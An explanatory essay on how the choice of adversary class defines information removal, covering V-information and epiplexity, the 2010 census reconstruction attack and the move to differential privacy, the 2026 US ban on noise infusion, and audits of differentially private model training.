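# Removed from whom: how the choice of adversary defines information removal in privacy, fairness and AI safety

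## What it means to say that information has been removed

Information removal is the practice of changing a dataset, a document or a trained model so that whoever receives it can no longer learn some particular thing from it. Statistical offices do this before they publish census tables, and hospitals do it before they share patient records. Machine-learning developers also attempt it, for example to make a hiring model ignore gender or to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from a language model before release. Whether the attempt has worked depends on who tries to get the information back. Some readers may be able to recover information that others cannot, so a claim of removal is incomplete unless it specifies which readers it covers.

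How much a reader can learn from an encrypted text depends on the reader's keys and computing power. Under RSA, a widely used cipher, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a second, private key has a quick way to decrypt it. A spy who intercepts the encrypted text without the private key learns nothing of practical use. The text still determines the message, so with unlimited time the spy could encrypt every possible message with the published key until one matched the intercept. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from intercepted messages of this kind. Classical information theory counts them as containing a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, although an interceptor could not extract it in practice. Claude Shannon, who founded the theory, had already observed that perfect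 secrecy is essentially impossible against an adversary with unbounded computing power. The exception, a random key as long as the message, is rarely practical. Cryptographers responded by working with adversaries of limited resources.

### Removal as a game

Cryptographers usually define security as a game, and privacy researchers have adopted this approach. In *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) surveyed the games used in machine-learning privacy. In each game, a challenger runs an experiment and gives an adversary some material, from which the adversary tries to guess a confidential value. They found versions of the same attack that differed in small details that could substantially change the results.

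In the removal game, a defender edits data that involve a secret and releases the result. An adversary from a class stated in advance studies the release, picks the best prediction rule available to that class, and guesses the secret. The information counts as removed, relative to that class, if no adversary in it does better than the best constant guess, which ignores the release. "Adversary" is a technical term here and does not imply hostility. An auditor who checks a model for bias and a monitor who reads an AI system's reasoning for signs of trouble are both adversaries in this sense.

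The comparison with a constant guess matters because raw success rates mislead. If 90% of the people in a dataset are right-handed, an adversary who always answers "right-handed" scores 90% without opening the file. Salem and colleagues therefore prefer a measure called advantage:

advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With a baseline of 90%, a success rate of 90% gives an advantage of 0, and a success rate of 95% gives 0.5. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to losses, where lower is better, and calls the loss of the best constant guess the "trivially attainable loss".

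The defender moves first, and the adversary then chooses a rule. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) describes a cooperative version with the same order. Alice announces what kind of classifier she can use, Bob encodes the data to suit her, and she then picks her classifier. A defender is in Bob's position but wants Alice to fail. If he misjudges what kind of classifier she can use, his encoding may not hinder her at all.

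### What fixes an adversary class

Five things fix an adversary class: its function class, its compute, its prior knowledge, its access and its goal.

The function class is the set of prediction rules that the adversary may use. A linear rule multiplies each released number by a weight and adds up the results, whereas a neural network can combine the numbers in far more complicated ways. Compute is the amount of calculation the adversary can do, both to find a rule and to run it. These two tasks can require vastly different amounts. For example, decryption is quick with the key, but searching for the key is infeasible. Most of the games that Salem and colleagues collected set no limit on the adversary's resources. A designer can add one, for example by capping the number of queries to a model.

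Prior knowledge is anything the adversary has before the release, such as a second dataset, familiarity with the population, or a description of the removal method. It raises the baseline as well as the score, so an adversary who already knew the answer gains nothing from the release. The secret must also be random within the game. Otherwise the class would include an adversary whose code already contains the right answer, and a statement about all adversaries would be meaningless.

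A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer encodes the input as a vector, a long list of numbers called a representation. The network computes these vectors with its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. An adversary with black-box access sees only the network's outputs to queries. Another may see the representations and train a probe on them. A probe is a classifier, often a small one, that a researcher fits to representations with known labels to test whether they can be used to predict an attribute. When a probe succeeds, the attribute is available to that kind of classifier. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because a different kind of classifier, or the same kind with more training data, might have succeeded.

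An adversary with white-box access has the model's weights and can change them as well as read them. For example, the adversary can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on another, usually much smaller, dataset. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour, so it can bring back an ability that the released model no longer displays.

The last part of defining an adversary is its goal and the loss that scores it. Under log loss, the adversary assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true one. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, about 0.15 bits for 90% and about 3.3 bits for 10%. Accuracy measures only whether the answer the adversary thought most likely was right. The goal also specifies whose secret the adversary is trying to learn. Salem and colleagues point out that an attack can perform no better than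 chance across a population and still do well against particular individuals.

### From mutual information to V-information

Write X for the release and Z for the secret. The entropy H(Z) is the average log loss of a guesser who knows how common each value of Z is and nothing more. The conditional entropy H(Z | X) is the average log loss of the best possible guesser who also sees X. Mutual information is the difference between them:

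I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

Dubois and colleagues explain that the best possible guesser here is the best of all predictors, with no limit on complexity or computation. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Z are statistically independent, meaning that seeing X does not change the probability of any value of Z. No function can then predict Z from X better than a constant guess, so the defender does not need to assume anything about the adversary's skill.

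Xu and colleagues keep the structure of this definition and restrict the guesser. They fix a set V of permitted predictors and define

H_V(Z | X) = the infimum, over all f in V, of E[−log₂ f(Z | X)]

H_V(Z) = the same infimum when f receives no input

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

Here f(Z | X) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the true value of the secret, E is the average over the population, and the infimum is the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. The first two quantities are V-entropies. The third is V-information, the number of bits by which X improves the best prediction available within V. To keep V-information from being negative, the definition requires that for any prediction a member of V can make, some member makes that prediction regardless of the input, so the adversary can always ignore X. V-information equals ordinary mutual information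 when V contains every predictor, and it is zero for every V when X and Z are independent.

Enlarging V can lower the V-entropies but never raise them. When V already contains all constant guesses, H_V(Z) equals H(Z) and cannot fall further, so a larger class extracts at least as much information as a smaller one inside it. Removal against a class therefore also holds against every smaller class it contains, but guarantees nothing beyond that class. Researchers in concept erasure, which edits representations to hide an attribute, call zero or near-zero V-information "guardedness".

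The restriction to V also makes estimation easier. Mutual information is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions. For V-information, Xu and colleagues prove error bounds that depend on the complexity of V and, for typical classes, shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. A defender can therefore check a claim about a V of modest complexity with a modest amount of data, though the claim covers only that V.

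That drawback appeared in the paper's own fairness experiment. The researchers took three standard datasets with sensitive attributes (gender in one, age in another, combinations of the two in the third) and trained representations to hide the attribute from one family of predictors. Then they tried to recover it with other families. The representations usually leaked least to the family used in training. In one case, the researchers trained against a predictor that takes a weighted vote among training examples. The resulting points looked evenly mixed, but a simple two-layer neural network still reached an AUC of 0.857. AUC is the chance that an attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation.

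V-information has its own weakness because it is an average. A release that fully exposes a one-bit secret for one person in a thousand and reveals nothing about the others leaks only about 0.001 bits on this measure. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a pointwise version that scores each case separately and would show that person's exposure.

### How computation creates usable information

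A basic theorem of Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality, rules out any gain from processing. For any function t,

I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

An unrestricted adversary can compute from X anything that an adversary can compute from t(X), by applying t first. This argument fails for a restricted class V, because V may not contain the rule "apply t, then predict". If t is decryption and V is a set of ordinary text classifiers, then I_V(X → Z) is close to zero for the encrypted text X, but I_V(t(X) → Z) is large for the decrypted text t(X).

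Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that nothing is violated, because the processing adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The second description is more careful, since the inequality still holds for mutual information and V-information is a different quantity. Under either description, a defender who scrambles data reversibly leaves the mutual information unchanged, and anyone who later finds a way to unscramble the data can let even the simplest adversary recover the secret.

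The effect does not require cryptography. Xu and colleagues also used videos of two handwritten digits that move by fixed rules, so every pair of frames has the same mutual information. The information usable by one image-predicting network fell, somewhat irregularly, as the frames grew further apart. The researchers could use this decline to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart, which they could not have done using mutual information.

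### A worked example with two signs

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the secret be their product, z = x₁x₂. The defender releases both signs. The secret is also equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a constant guess of 50% has a log loss of 1 bit.

A linear predictor computes a score s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and turns it into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that z is +1. Its log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−zs)). Consider the average of zs over the four equally likely cases. It is the average of bz + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁, because x₁z = x₂ and x₂z = x₁, and each of those terms averages to zero. The loss is a convex function of zs, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss is at least the loss at the average, which is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. No choice of weights beats the constant guess, and linear predictors extract 0 bits. (Belrose and colleagues use the same inequality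 for a general result on linear predictors, which applies whenever the groups to be told apart have the same average vector. Here both groups average to zero.)

If the predictor can multiply its inputs, it can use the score s = c·x₁x₂. The loss is then log₂(1 + e^(−c)), which is about 0.45 bits at c = 1 and 0.07 bits at c = 3, and approaches zero as c grows, so this class of predictors extracts the full 1 bit. Adding the product to the release as a third number would let linear predictors extract the same bit, although it would not increase the mutual information.

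Each sign alone is independent of z, so an adversary who sees only x₁ learns nothing about z, however powerful it is. But if that adversary already knows x₂ from another source, it knows whether z is x₁ or −x₁, and can recover z with a linear rule instead of multiplication.

The zero for linear predictors also depends on the loss. Suppose the adversary wants accuracy, and guesses +1 whenever the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive:

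| x₁ | x₂ | Secret z | Score | Guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | right |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | right |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | right |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | wrong |

This linear rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. However, the same score has an average log loss of 1.44 bits, which is worse than a prediction made without any information, because it assigns high probability to the wrong answer in the fourth case.

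Accuracy can also be high when the gain under log loss is small. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability barely above one half. If that probability is 51%, the classifier gains only 0.03 bits under log loss, even though its accuracy is perfect. An adversary free to sharpen those probabilities would soon gain the full bit, so the example mainly shows the risk of measuring leakage with a single underconfident classifier.

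### Epiplexity and the cost of finding a predictor

V-information depends only on whether a good predictor exists in V, not on whether anyone can find it. If V contains every fast program, it contains the one with the spy's missing key written into it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise a version of this objection in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, noting that the limits in V-entropy apply to using a predictor but not to the time needed to obtain it.

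Their alternative begins with all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and selects the one that minimises

length of P in bits + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The second term, evaluated for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string has no more Shannon entropy than the seed, but Finzi and colleagues prove that it has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any polynomial-time observer that doesn't know the seed.

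Their experiments with cellular automata, rows of cells that update by a fixed rule, bear more directly on removal. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. The models made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, which is just as short, the loss kept falling as the researchers used more compute. A defender who tested either rule against a weak adversary might conclude that it hid the starting row's influence, but only the conclusion about rule 30 would have held at the larger amounts of compute tried.

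The objection to V-entropy also applies in part to the formal definition, because its minimum can fall on a short program that nobody knows how to write. This is less of a problem for the practical estimates, which encode an actual training run and count its computing time against the budget. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) also sets separate limits on the observer's model size and on its computation at the time of use. However, such estimates are slow to produce. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the existing methods don't give a network a training signal that takes little compute to produce for each batch of data, so a defender cannot yet simply train a representation to score well on them.

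## Census tables protected against every adversary

A statistical office cannot choose who reads its tables. They stay public permanently, so a reader in twenty years may have faster computers and new datasets to compare them with. Title 13, the census statute, nevertheless forbids the US Census Bureau from publishing anything that would let readers identify a particular person's data. In 2010 the Bureau used a method whose strength depended on what readers knew and tried. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy, a guarantee that covers every reader.

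### Swapped records in 2010

Before compiling the 2010 tables, the Bureau swapped the locations of some households in its records, so a reader who spotted an unusual household in one neighbourhood's figures could not be certain that it lived there. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret, because readers who knew the details might have undone some of the protection. boyd and Sarathy's *Differential Perspectives*, a study of the controversy over the 2020 census, reports that the Bureau's leaders already worried that the 2010 data might be vulnerable, but had no time to build a replacement for swapping.

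The Bureau restricted individual records much more than tables. It released records for only a 10% sample of people, and gave each person's location only as an area of at least 100,000 inhabitants. From the same swapped file, it published counts for single census blocks, some of which had one resident. The 2010 tables contained more than 150 billion statistics. This policy was based on the assumption that tables reveal less than the records behind them.

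### The attack on the 2010 tables

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption for the Bureau. They first tried to rebuild the swapped records from the tables. This is easy for one block in Yankton, South Dakota, where one table lists a single resident, who is White, another lists a man aged 25 to 29, and a third lists a non-Hispanic person. Combining the three tables gives a full record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published count as an equation whose unknowns are the numbers of people of each type, and used standard optimisation software to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and reconstructed each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

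Several sets of records may fit the same tables, so the researchers also calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution, with most adult ages given as ranges, as in the block tables. Anyone can repeat this calculation with public data and learn which blocks were reconstructed exactly. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people in such blocks fell to 83 million, so the extra tables had helped the adversary.

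Swapping had already altered some of the rebuilt records, and none of them had names, so the researchers next matched them to a list of named people by block, sex and age. They then copied the race and ethnicity from each record to the matching name. They did this with two lists. One came from commercial databases of the time, and only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age range. The other contained the names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent an adversary with excellent data. Neither list included race or ethnicity, so the researchers could check the copied values against people's confidential answers.

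They compared the attack with two ways of guessing from a block's overall make-up. One always picks the most common combination of race and ethnicity, and the other picks each combination as often as it occurs in the block. With the high-quality list, the shares of correct answers among the matches were:

| People | Attack | Most common group | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone matched | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
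| People outside their block's most common group, in exactly reconstructed blocks | 68.5% | 1.7% | 17.2% |
| Those among them with a unique sex and age range in the block | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

With the commercial list, the attack was right for 41.2% of everyone matched, less often than the most-common guess. It was still right for 95.4% of the people in the last row. The census counted 3.4 million such people. With the high-quality list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and got 2.3 million right.

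The demographers Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) had objected that an attack of this kind does little better than chance, which is true of the national average. The attack's advantage over the better of the two guesses is about 0.06 across everyone matched, but 0.94 for the people in the last row, whom swapping was supposed to protect.

An adversary also needs to know which matches to trust. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) raised the concern that many different reconstructions might fit the same tables. The exact reconstruction of blocks containing 97 million people answers this concern well. An outsider would find it harder to confirm that a record belongs to a named person and that swapping has not changed it. Abowd and colleagues reply that an adversary could check a sample through fieldwork or a small survey, or rely on the accuracy rates that the Bureau has now published. The published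 rates are less useful than they appear, because the researchers sorted people into the rows above by their confidential answers. An outsider would have to sort them by reconstructed race and ethnicity, for which the success rate may differ. A survey could measure that rate, so the need to confirm matches makes the attack more laborious but does not prevent it.

### A bound that covers every adversary

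Differential privacy, which four cryptographers proposed in 2006, requires randomness. Let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into a release and adds random noise on the way. Let D₁ and D₂ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) ∈ S) + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and the probabilities come only from the noise. The smaller ε and δ are, the less any one record can affect what the office publishes. Machine-learning developers apply the same definition to training, treating the trained model as the release.

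*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a count of 52-year-old women. The count is 523 with the record of a woman called Jessie, and 522 if someone else's record replaces hers. Suppose the office sets ε = 1 and adds a random whole number k with probability proportional to e^(−|k|). It will then publish "523" with probability 46% if Jessie's record is in the data and 17% if it is not. The first probability is e times the second, the largest ratio the definition allows when δ is 0.

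The parameter δ permits rare exceptions. Kifer and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading it as the probability that the ratio exceeds e^ε. The parameter does limit the probability of a release that would prove D₂ was not the dataset. A procedure that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Experts therefore recommend a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

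The definition covers any function because it covers every set S. Take any rule that outputs "yes" or "no" to a question about Jessie based on the release, and let S be the set of releases for which it outputs "yes". With δ = 0, the rule outputs "yes" at most e^ε times as often when the data include her record as when they include a substitute. This bound holds however the rule works and however long it takes to run, so unlimited computing power does not help. Computational differential privacy is a weaker version that covers only adversaries with limited computing power. Because the definition already allows for all possible processing, later processing cannot make hidden information usable, which it can do under V-information.

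The bound holds for every pair of datasets, so it does not depend on what the adversary already knows. The adversary may know every record except Jessie's and exactly how M works. The Bureau could therefore publish the source code of its 2020 system, whereas it had kept the details of swapping secret. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who can see the confidential records or the random numbers.

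Bayes' rule turns the definition into a limit on guessing. Suppose an adversary who knows everyone else's record is deciding between two possible records for Jessie, and δ is 0. Then

odds after the release = odds before × P(release | D₁) / P(release | D₂) ≤ odds before × e^ε

If the two records seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds were 1, and the adversary's certainty can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 that is 2.718 / 3.718, or 0.73. An adversary who knows less about other people may also learn general facts from the release, so its starting odds are the ones it would have reached from tables compiled with a substitute for Jessie's record.

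### The budget used in 2020

If an office makes several releases from the same data, the total privacy loss ε is at most the sum of the separate values, so officials can treat ε as a budget and divide it among tables. Older methods have no such rule, and two releases that each look safe may still expose individual records when a reader combines them.

The first test versions of the 2020 tables had an ε of 4.0 for data on persons and 0.5 for data on housing, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The next version raised these to 10.3 and 1.9. After users asked for more accuracy, the Census Bureau (2021) settled on 17.14 and 2.47, a total of 19.61, for the tables that states use to redraw voting districts. The formula gives these limits on an adversary's certainty:

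| ε | Starting from even odds | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 4.5 (first tests) | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| 12.2 (April 2021 test) | 99.9995% | 99.5% |
| 19.61 (final) | 99.9999997% | 99.9997% |

These figures treat δ as 0, but the 2020 system used a form of Gaussian noise, for which the official ε holds only together with a small δ. Even so, a limit of 99.9999997%, taken alone, would permit a release that nearly revealed a person's record.

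The worst case can be extremely unlikely, however, when an office divides its privacy budget into small amounts. Suppose it answers the same yes-or-no question about a person 196 times, with fresh noise and an ε of 0.1 each time. Each answer is true with probability 52.5%, and the total ε is 19.6. An adversary who takes the majority answer will be right about 76% of the time. If the office had used the whole 19.6 on one answer, that answer would be wrong about once in 325 million times, so the same total ε can give very different protection in practice. The 2020 system divided its budget among many tables and geographic levels, as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains, so the total overstates what a typical person loses.

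Abowd and colleagues also ran their attack on 2010 data that they had processed with the final 2020 settings. For the people in the last row of the earlier table, the attack's success rate fell from 95.2% to 21.8%, close to the 20.2% achieved by proportional guessing. Swapping gave much less protection. The attack was right 97.4% of the time when the researchers swapped 5% of housing units and 77.9% when they swapped half, although swapping half made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. These results are strong evidence that the 2020 settings protect against one kind of adversary, but the guarantee against all adversaries is much weaker, since an ε near 20 does not exclude a better attack.

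### What differential privacy leaves in the tables

A differentially private table can still reveal a lot about individuals. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of the residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as White alone. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can infer her race with 96.7% confidence. The same inference would work even if she had never returned her census form, so it is not a privacy loss under differential privacy. Similarly, a study that links smoking to cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who didn't take part.

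Differential privacy limits only what Jane's own record adds to the tables, so the tables can still be statistically dependent on her race. An adversary who learns her race from data on her neighbours has not broken the guarantee. The bound also applies to one record at a time. For something that all four members of a family reported, the maximum factor by which the tables can change an adversary's odds rises from e^ε to e^(4ε).

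Some economists think this is the wrong quantity to measure. Hotz and colleagues (2022) called for a moratorium on differential privacy and proposed using absolute risk, the probability that an adversary links a record to a person and correctly infers something sensitive. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, extend a medical analogy from that proposal. They compare absolute risk to a patient's chance of dying within some number of months, and the counterfactual risk behind differential privacy to the difference in mortality between patients who took a drug and those who took a placebo.

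People have good reason to care about their absolute risk of disclosure, but it is a poor measure of how well the Bureau's method protects them. If a neighbour already knows Jane's race, her absolute risk is high even when the Bureau publishes only a very noisy count of the national population. Calculating absolute risk also requires assumptions about what adversaries know, which may be wrong or go out of date. Hotz and colleagues complained that differential privacy rules out "an essentially unconstrained number of statistics". Jarmin and colleagues answer that any method must do so, because enough accurate statistics would amount to the confidential data themselves.

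That last answer is decisive because it follows from the mathematics of reconstruction. The researchers' wider comparison is less decisive. They scored each approach against a list of desirable properties, and the counterfactual approach had the most, though none had them all. But one of those properties was that general inferences should not count as breaches, which is the point in dispute. Many of the researchers also worked for the Bureau, whose decision they were defending.

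Complaints about accuracy are harder to dismiss. The National Academies supported the aim of the 2020 system but found that it substantially delayed the data, led the Bureau to publish considerably less, and lowered the quality of some of what it did publish.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise infusion in any statistical product. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset. The policy applies to everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or merging categories. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially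 defeat a product's accuracy or usability. The policy also states that it must not be read as conflicting with any law, so Title 13 still applies.

The permitted methods, as the order defines them, involve no randomness, which is enough to rule out differential privacy. A procedure without randomness produces a given table with probability 0 or 1. If changing one record ever changes the table, the inequality that defines differential privacy fails for every ε and every δ below 1. Without differential privacy, what readers can learn depends on what else they know and which other tables they have.

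Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that six other researchers signed, gives an example of coarsening that fails. Two towns each have one brewery and one bottling company, and every published figure combines two firms. With invented numbers, the figures might be:

- 42 employees in the northern town's two firms
- 28 employees in the southern town's two firms
- 50 employees in the two breweries
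- 38 employees in the two publicly owned firms, which are the northern brewery and the southern bottler

The northern brewery must then employ (38 − 28 + 50) / 2 = 30 people, and subtraction gives 12 for the northern bottler, 20 for the southern brewery and 8 for the southern bottler. Rounding, which the order also allows, would leave only a range for each firm. But the true number would certainly lie in that range, and each further table could narrow it.

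Dwork and her co-signatories also object that the order is political. They quote a claim by the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director, that differential privacy makes it impossible to ascertain individuals' citizenship status. Dwork helped invent differential privacy and Abowd, another signatory, worked on its introduction at the Bureau, so both have a stake in it. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) also criticizes the procedure, noting that the order took effect at once, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' own experts.

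To justify the order, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. A reader's comment under Dwork's post gives an example from Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic village in New York, where the 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans and nobody can tell from the tables whether these people exist. The BEA had been about to adopt noise infusion but now uses aggregation and rounding, and says this lets it publish more data. The Data Foundation, a data-policy nonprofit, treats the order partly as a policy choice about acceptable risk.

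Officials may reasonably decide how much risk to accept, but the order does not specify an amount. It restricts the methods agencies can use, and they must work out how much they can still publish legally. They may be able to publish very little for small areas. When Abowd and colleagues applied the suppression rules of the 1980 census to the redistricting tables, they had to withhold up to 87.7% of the tables for individual blocks, and the result still had no provable defence against reconstruction.

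The order is in force, but the agencies have only begun to carry it out. In August 2026 the Census Bureau explained that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. Tables already published will stay as they are. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing its largest annual survey, the American Community Survey, by 2029. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) reports that the survey's one-year data for 2025 are already late and that the Bureau has postponed them indefinitely. Officials have conceded that the rule will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

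## One person's record in a trained model

A developer who trains a model on personal records and lets others use it is publishing something computed from those records, much as a census office does when it publishes statistics. The usual test for whether the model leaks information about those records is membership inference, in which an adversary guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. If all the training records came from patients with one illness, learning that a person's record was included reveals that person's diagnosis.

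Developers can promise that no single record ever had much influence on the model. Private training supports this promise with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any release. Certified removal promises to delete a record on request and leave a model much like one that never used it. Even when the deletion was perfect, an adversary who kept a copy of the old model can sometimes recover the deleted record.

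### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The developer takes a random batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The weights then move a short way in the opposite direction. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, describe the standard private version, DP-SGD, which works as follows:

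1. Calculate the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
2. Clip it by multiplying g by min(1, b/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length and b is a fixed limit. If b is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to b.
4. Move the weights against the result, and repeat with a new batch.
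5. Calculate the total privacy loss over all the steps.

Without clipping, one unusual record could change the weights by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide its effect. Each noisy update is a differentially private release, so a developer can in principle add up the privacy losses. For accurate networks, simple addition gives an ε above 10,000, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. A more careful calculation called the moments accountant brought ε below 10 for the same algorithm.

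Because the calculation goes step by step, its bound holds even against an adversary who sees the model after every step. Most developers release only the final model, but nobody had a general way to use that fact to prove a tighter bound for deep networks. The proof also allows the adversary to choose the gradient that a record contributes, and it holds for any training data, however unusual.

### Six adversaries tested in 2021

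Nasr and colleagues built adversaries of increasing strength to find out which of these powers mattered. In each trial, the adversary specified two datasets that differed in one example. The trainer picked one of the datasets at random and ran DP-SGD on it, and the adversary guessed which dataset it was. When δ is negligible, differential privacy limits the true positive rate of any yes-or-no rule, including the adversary's guess, to e^ε times its false positive rate.

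An attack's success therefore gives a minimum for ε, equal to the natural logarithm of the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. In the weakest attack, on a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, these rates were 1.7% and 0.2%, which gives a minimum of about 2.1. But the researchers ran only 1,000 trials, and the highest minimum they could support with 95% confidence was 0.31. The measurements below are all cautious minimums of this kind.

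| Adversary's powers | Proved limit on ε | Measured minimum | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries the final model about a random record | 4 | 0.31 | 8% |
| Designs the record and sees every intermediate model | 2 | 0.25 | 13% |
| Also designs a new record at every step | 2 | 0.37 | 19% |
| Inserts a gradient of its own choice | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Also designs the rest of the training data | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |

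The rows use different datasets and limits, so the shares are only roughly comparable. A sixth adversary, who designed the record but saw only the final model, did nearly as well as the one who saw every intermediate model. This suggests that hiding the intermediate models protects people less than one might expect.

The last two adversaries planted a watermark. They chose weights that hardly moved during training, pushed half of them up and half down, and later looked for the difference. With ordinary training data, the gradients of the other examples also changed those weights and made the watermark harder to detect. The strongest adversary prevented this by labelling all the other examples with the untrained model's own predictions, which made their gradients zero, and by setting the learning rate to zero, which kept them there. Only the deliberately added noise then obscured the watermark.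 The proof accounts for that noise almost exactly, so the bound was tight for this training run, in which the model learned nothing.

Nobody would train a useful model like that, but the result showed that better mathematics alone could no longer lower the ε of DP-SGD by much. Further progress would need a different algorithm or a restricted adversary. The low scores of the weaker adversaries are less conclusive, since someone may invent a better attack. They are least reassuring in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending in gradients, because a malicious participant can choose its gradients and see the intermediate models.

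Later audits have considered more limited adversaries. *Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes white-box audits, which use the intermediate models, from hidden-state audits, which use only the final model but may still interfere during training. In a black-box audit, the adversary can only plant records at the start and query the finished model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) recommends audits for estimating leakage to such realistic adversaries, where theory offers little. Theorists have since made some progress, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) cites settings in which hiding the intermediate models provably improves privacy, sometimes by a lot.

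An audit can also expose a mistake in the guarantee. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) argues that the standard analysis treats DP-SGD as a simpler procedure than the one developers run. Its audits of four implementations, including the one in Meta's Opacus library, measured more leakage than the standard guarantee allows. That shouldn't happen if the guarantee describes the software correctly, so users of these implementations may have less protection than they think, even against the adversary the proof was meant to cover.

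### What the noise costs and whom it stops

Noise also makes models less accurate. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, calculated how much of it the worst-case adversary makes necessary. They studied one pass through shuffled data, divided into M batches. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise as a multiple of the clipping limit. They prove that at least one of these must hold:

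σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

κ ≥ (1/√8) × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

κ measures how far the adversary's error rates can be from those of random guessing. If false alarms and misses both occur at rate a, then κ = (1 − 2a)/√2, which is zero when a is one half. For 1,000 updates, either σ is at least 0.27 or the adversary can be right at least 72% of the time. Raising the number of updates to a million lowers the noise threshold only to 0.19. In the experiments, even noise at the threshold reduced accuracy substantially.

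An adversary who is right 72% of the time is roughly what ε = 1 permits, so for a single pass the theorem is a problem only for developers who want a stronger guarantee. Real training makes many passes, and this is a larger problem because standard calculations then give values of ε far above 10. Ertan and van Dijk blame the definition of the adversary, who sees every noisy update, rather than the algorithm.

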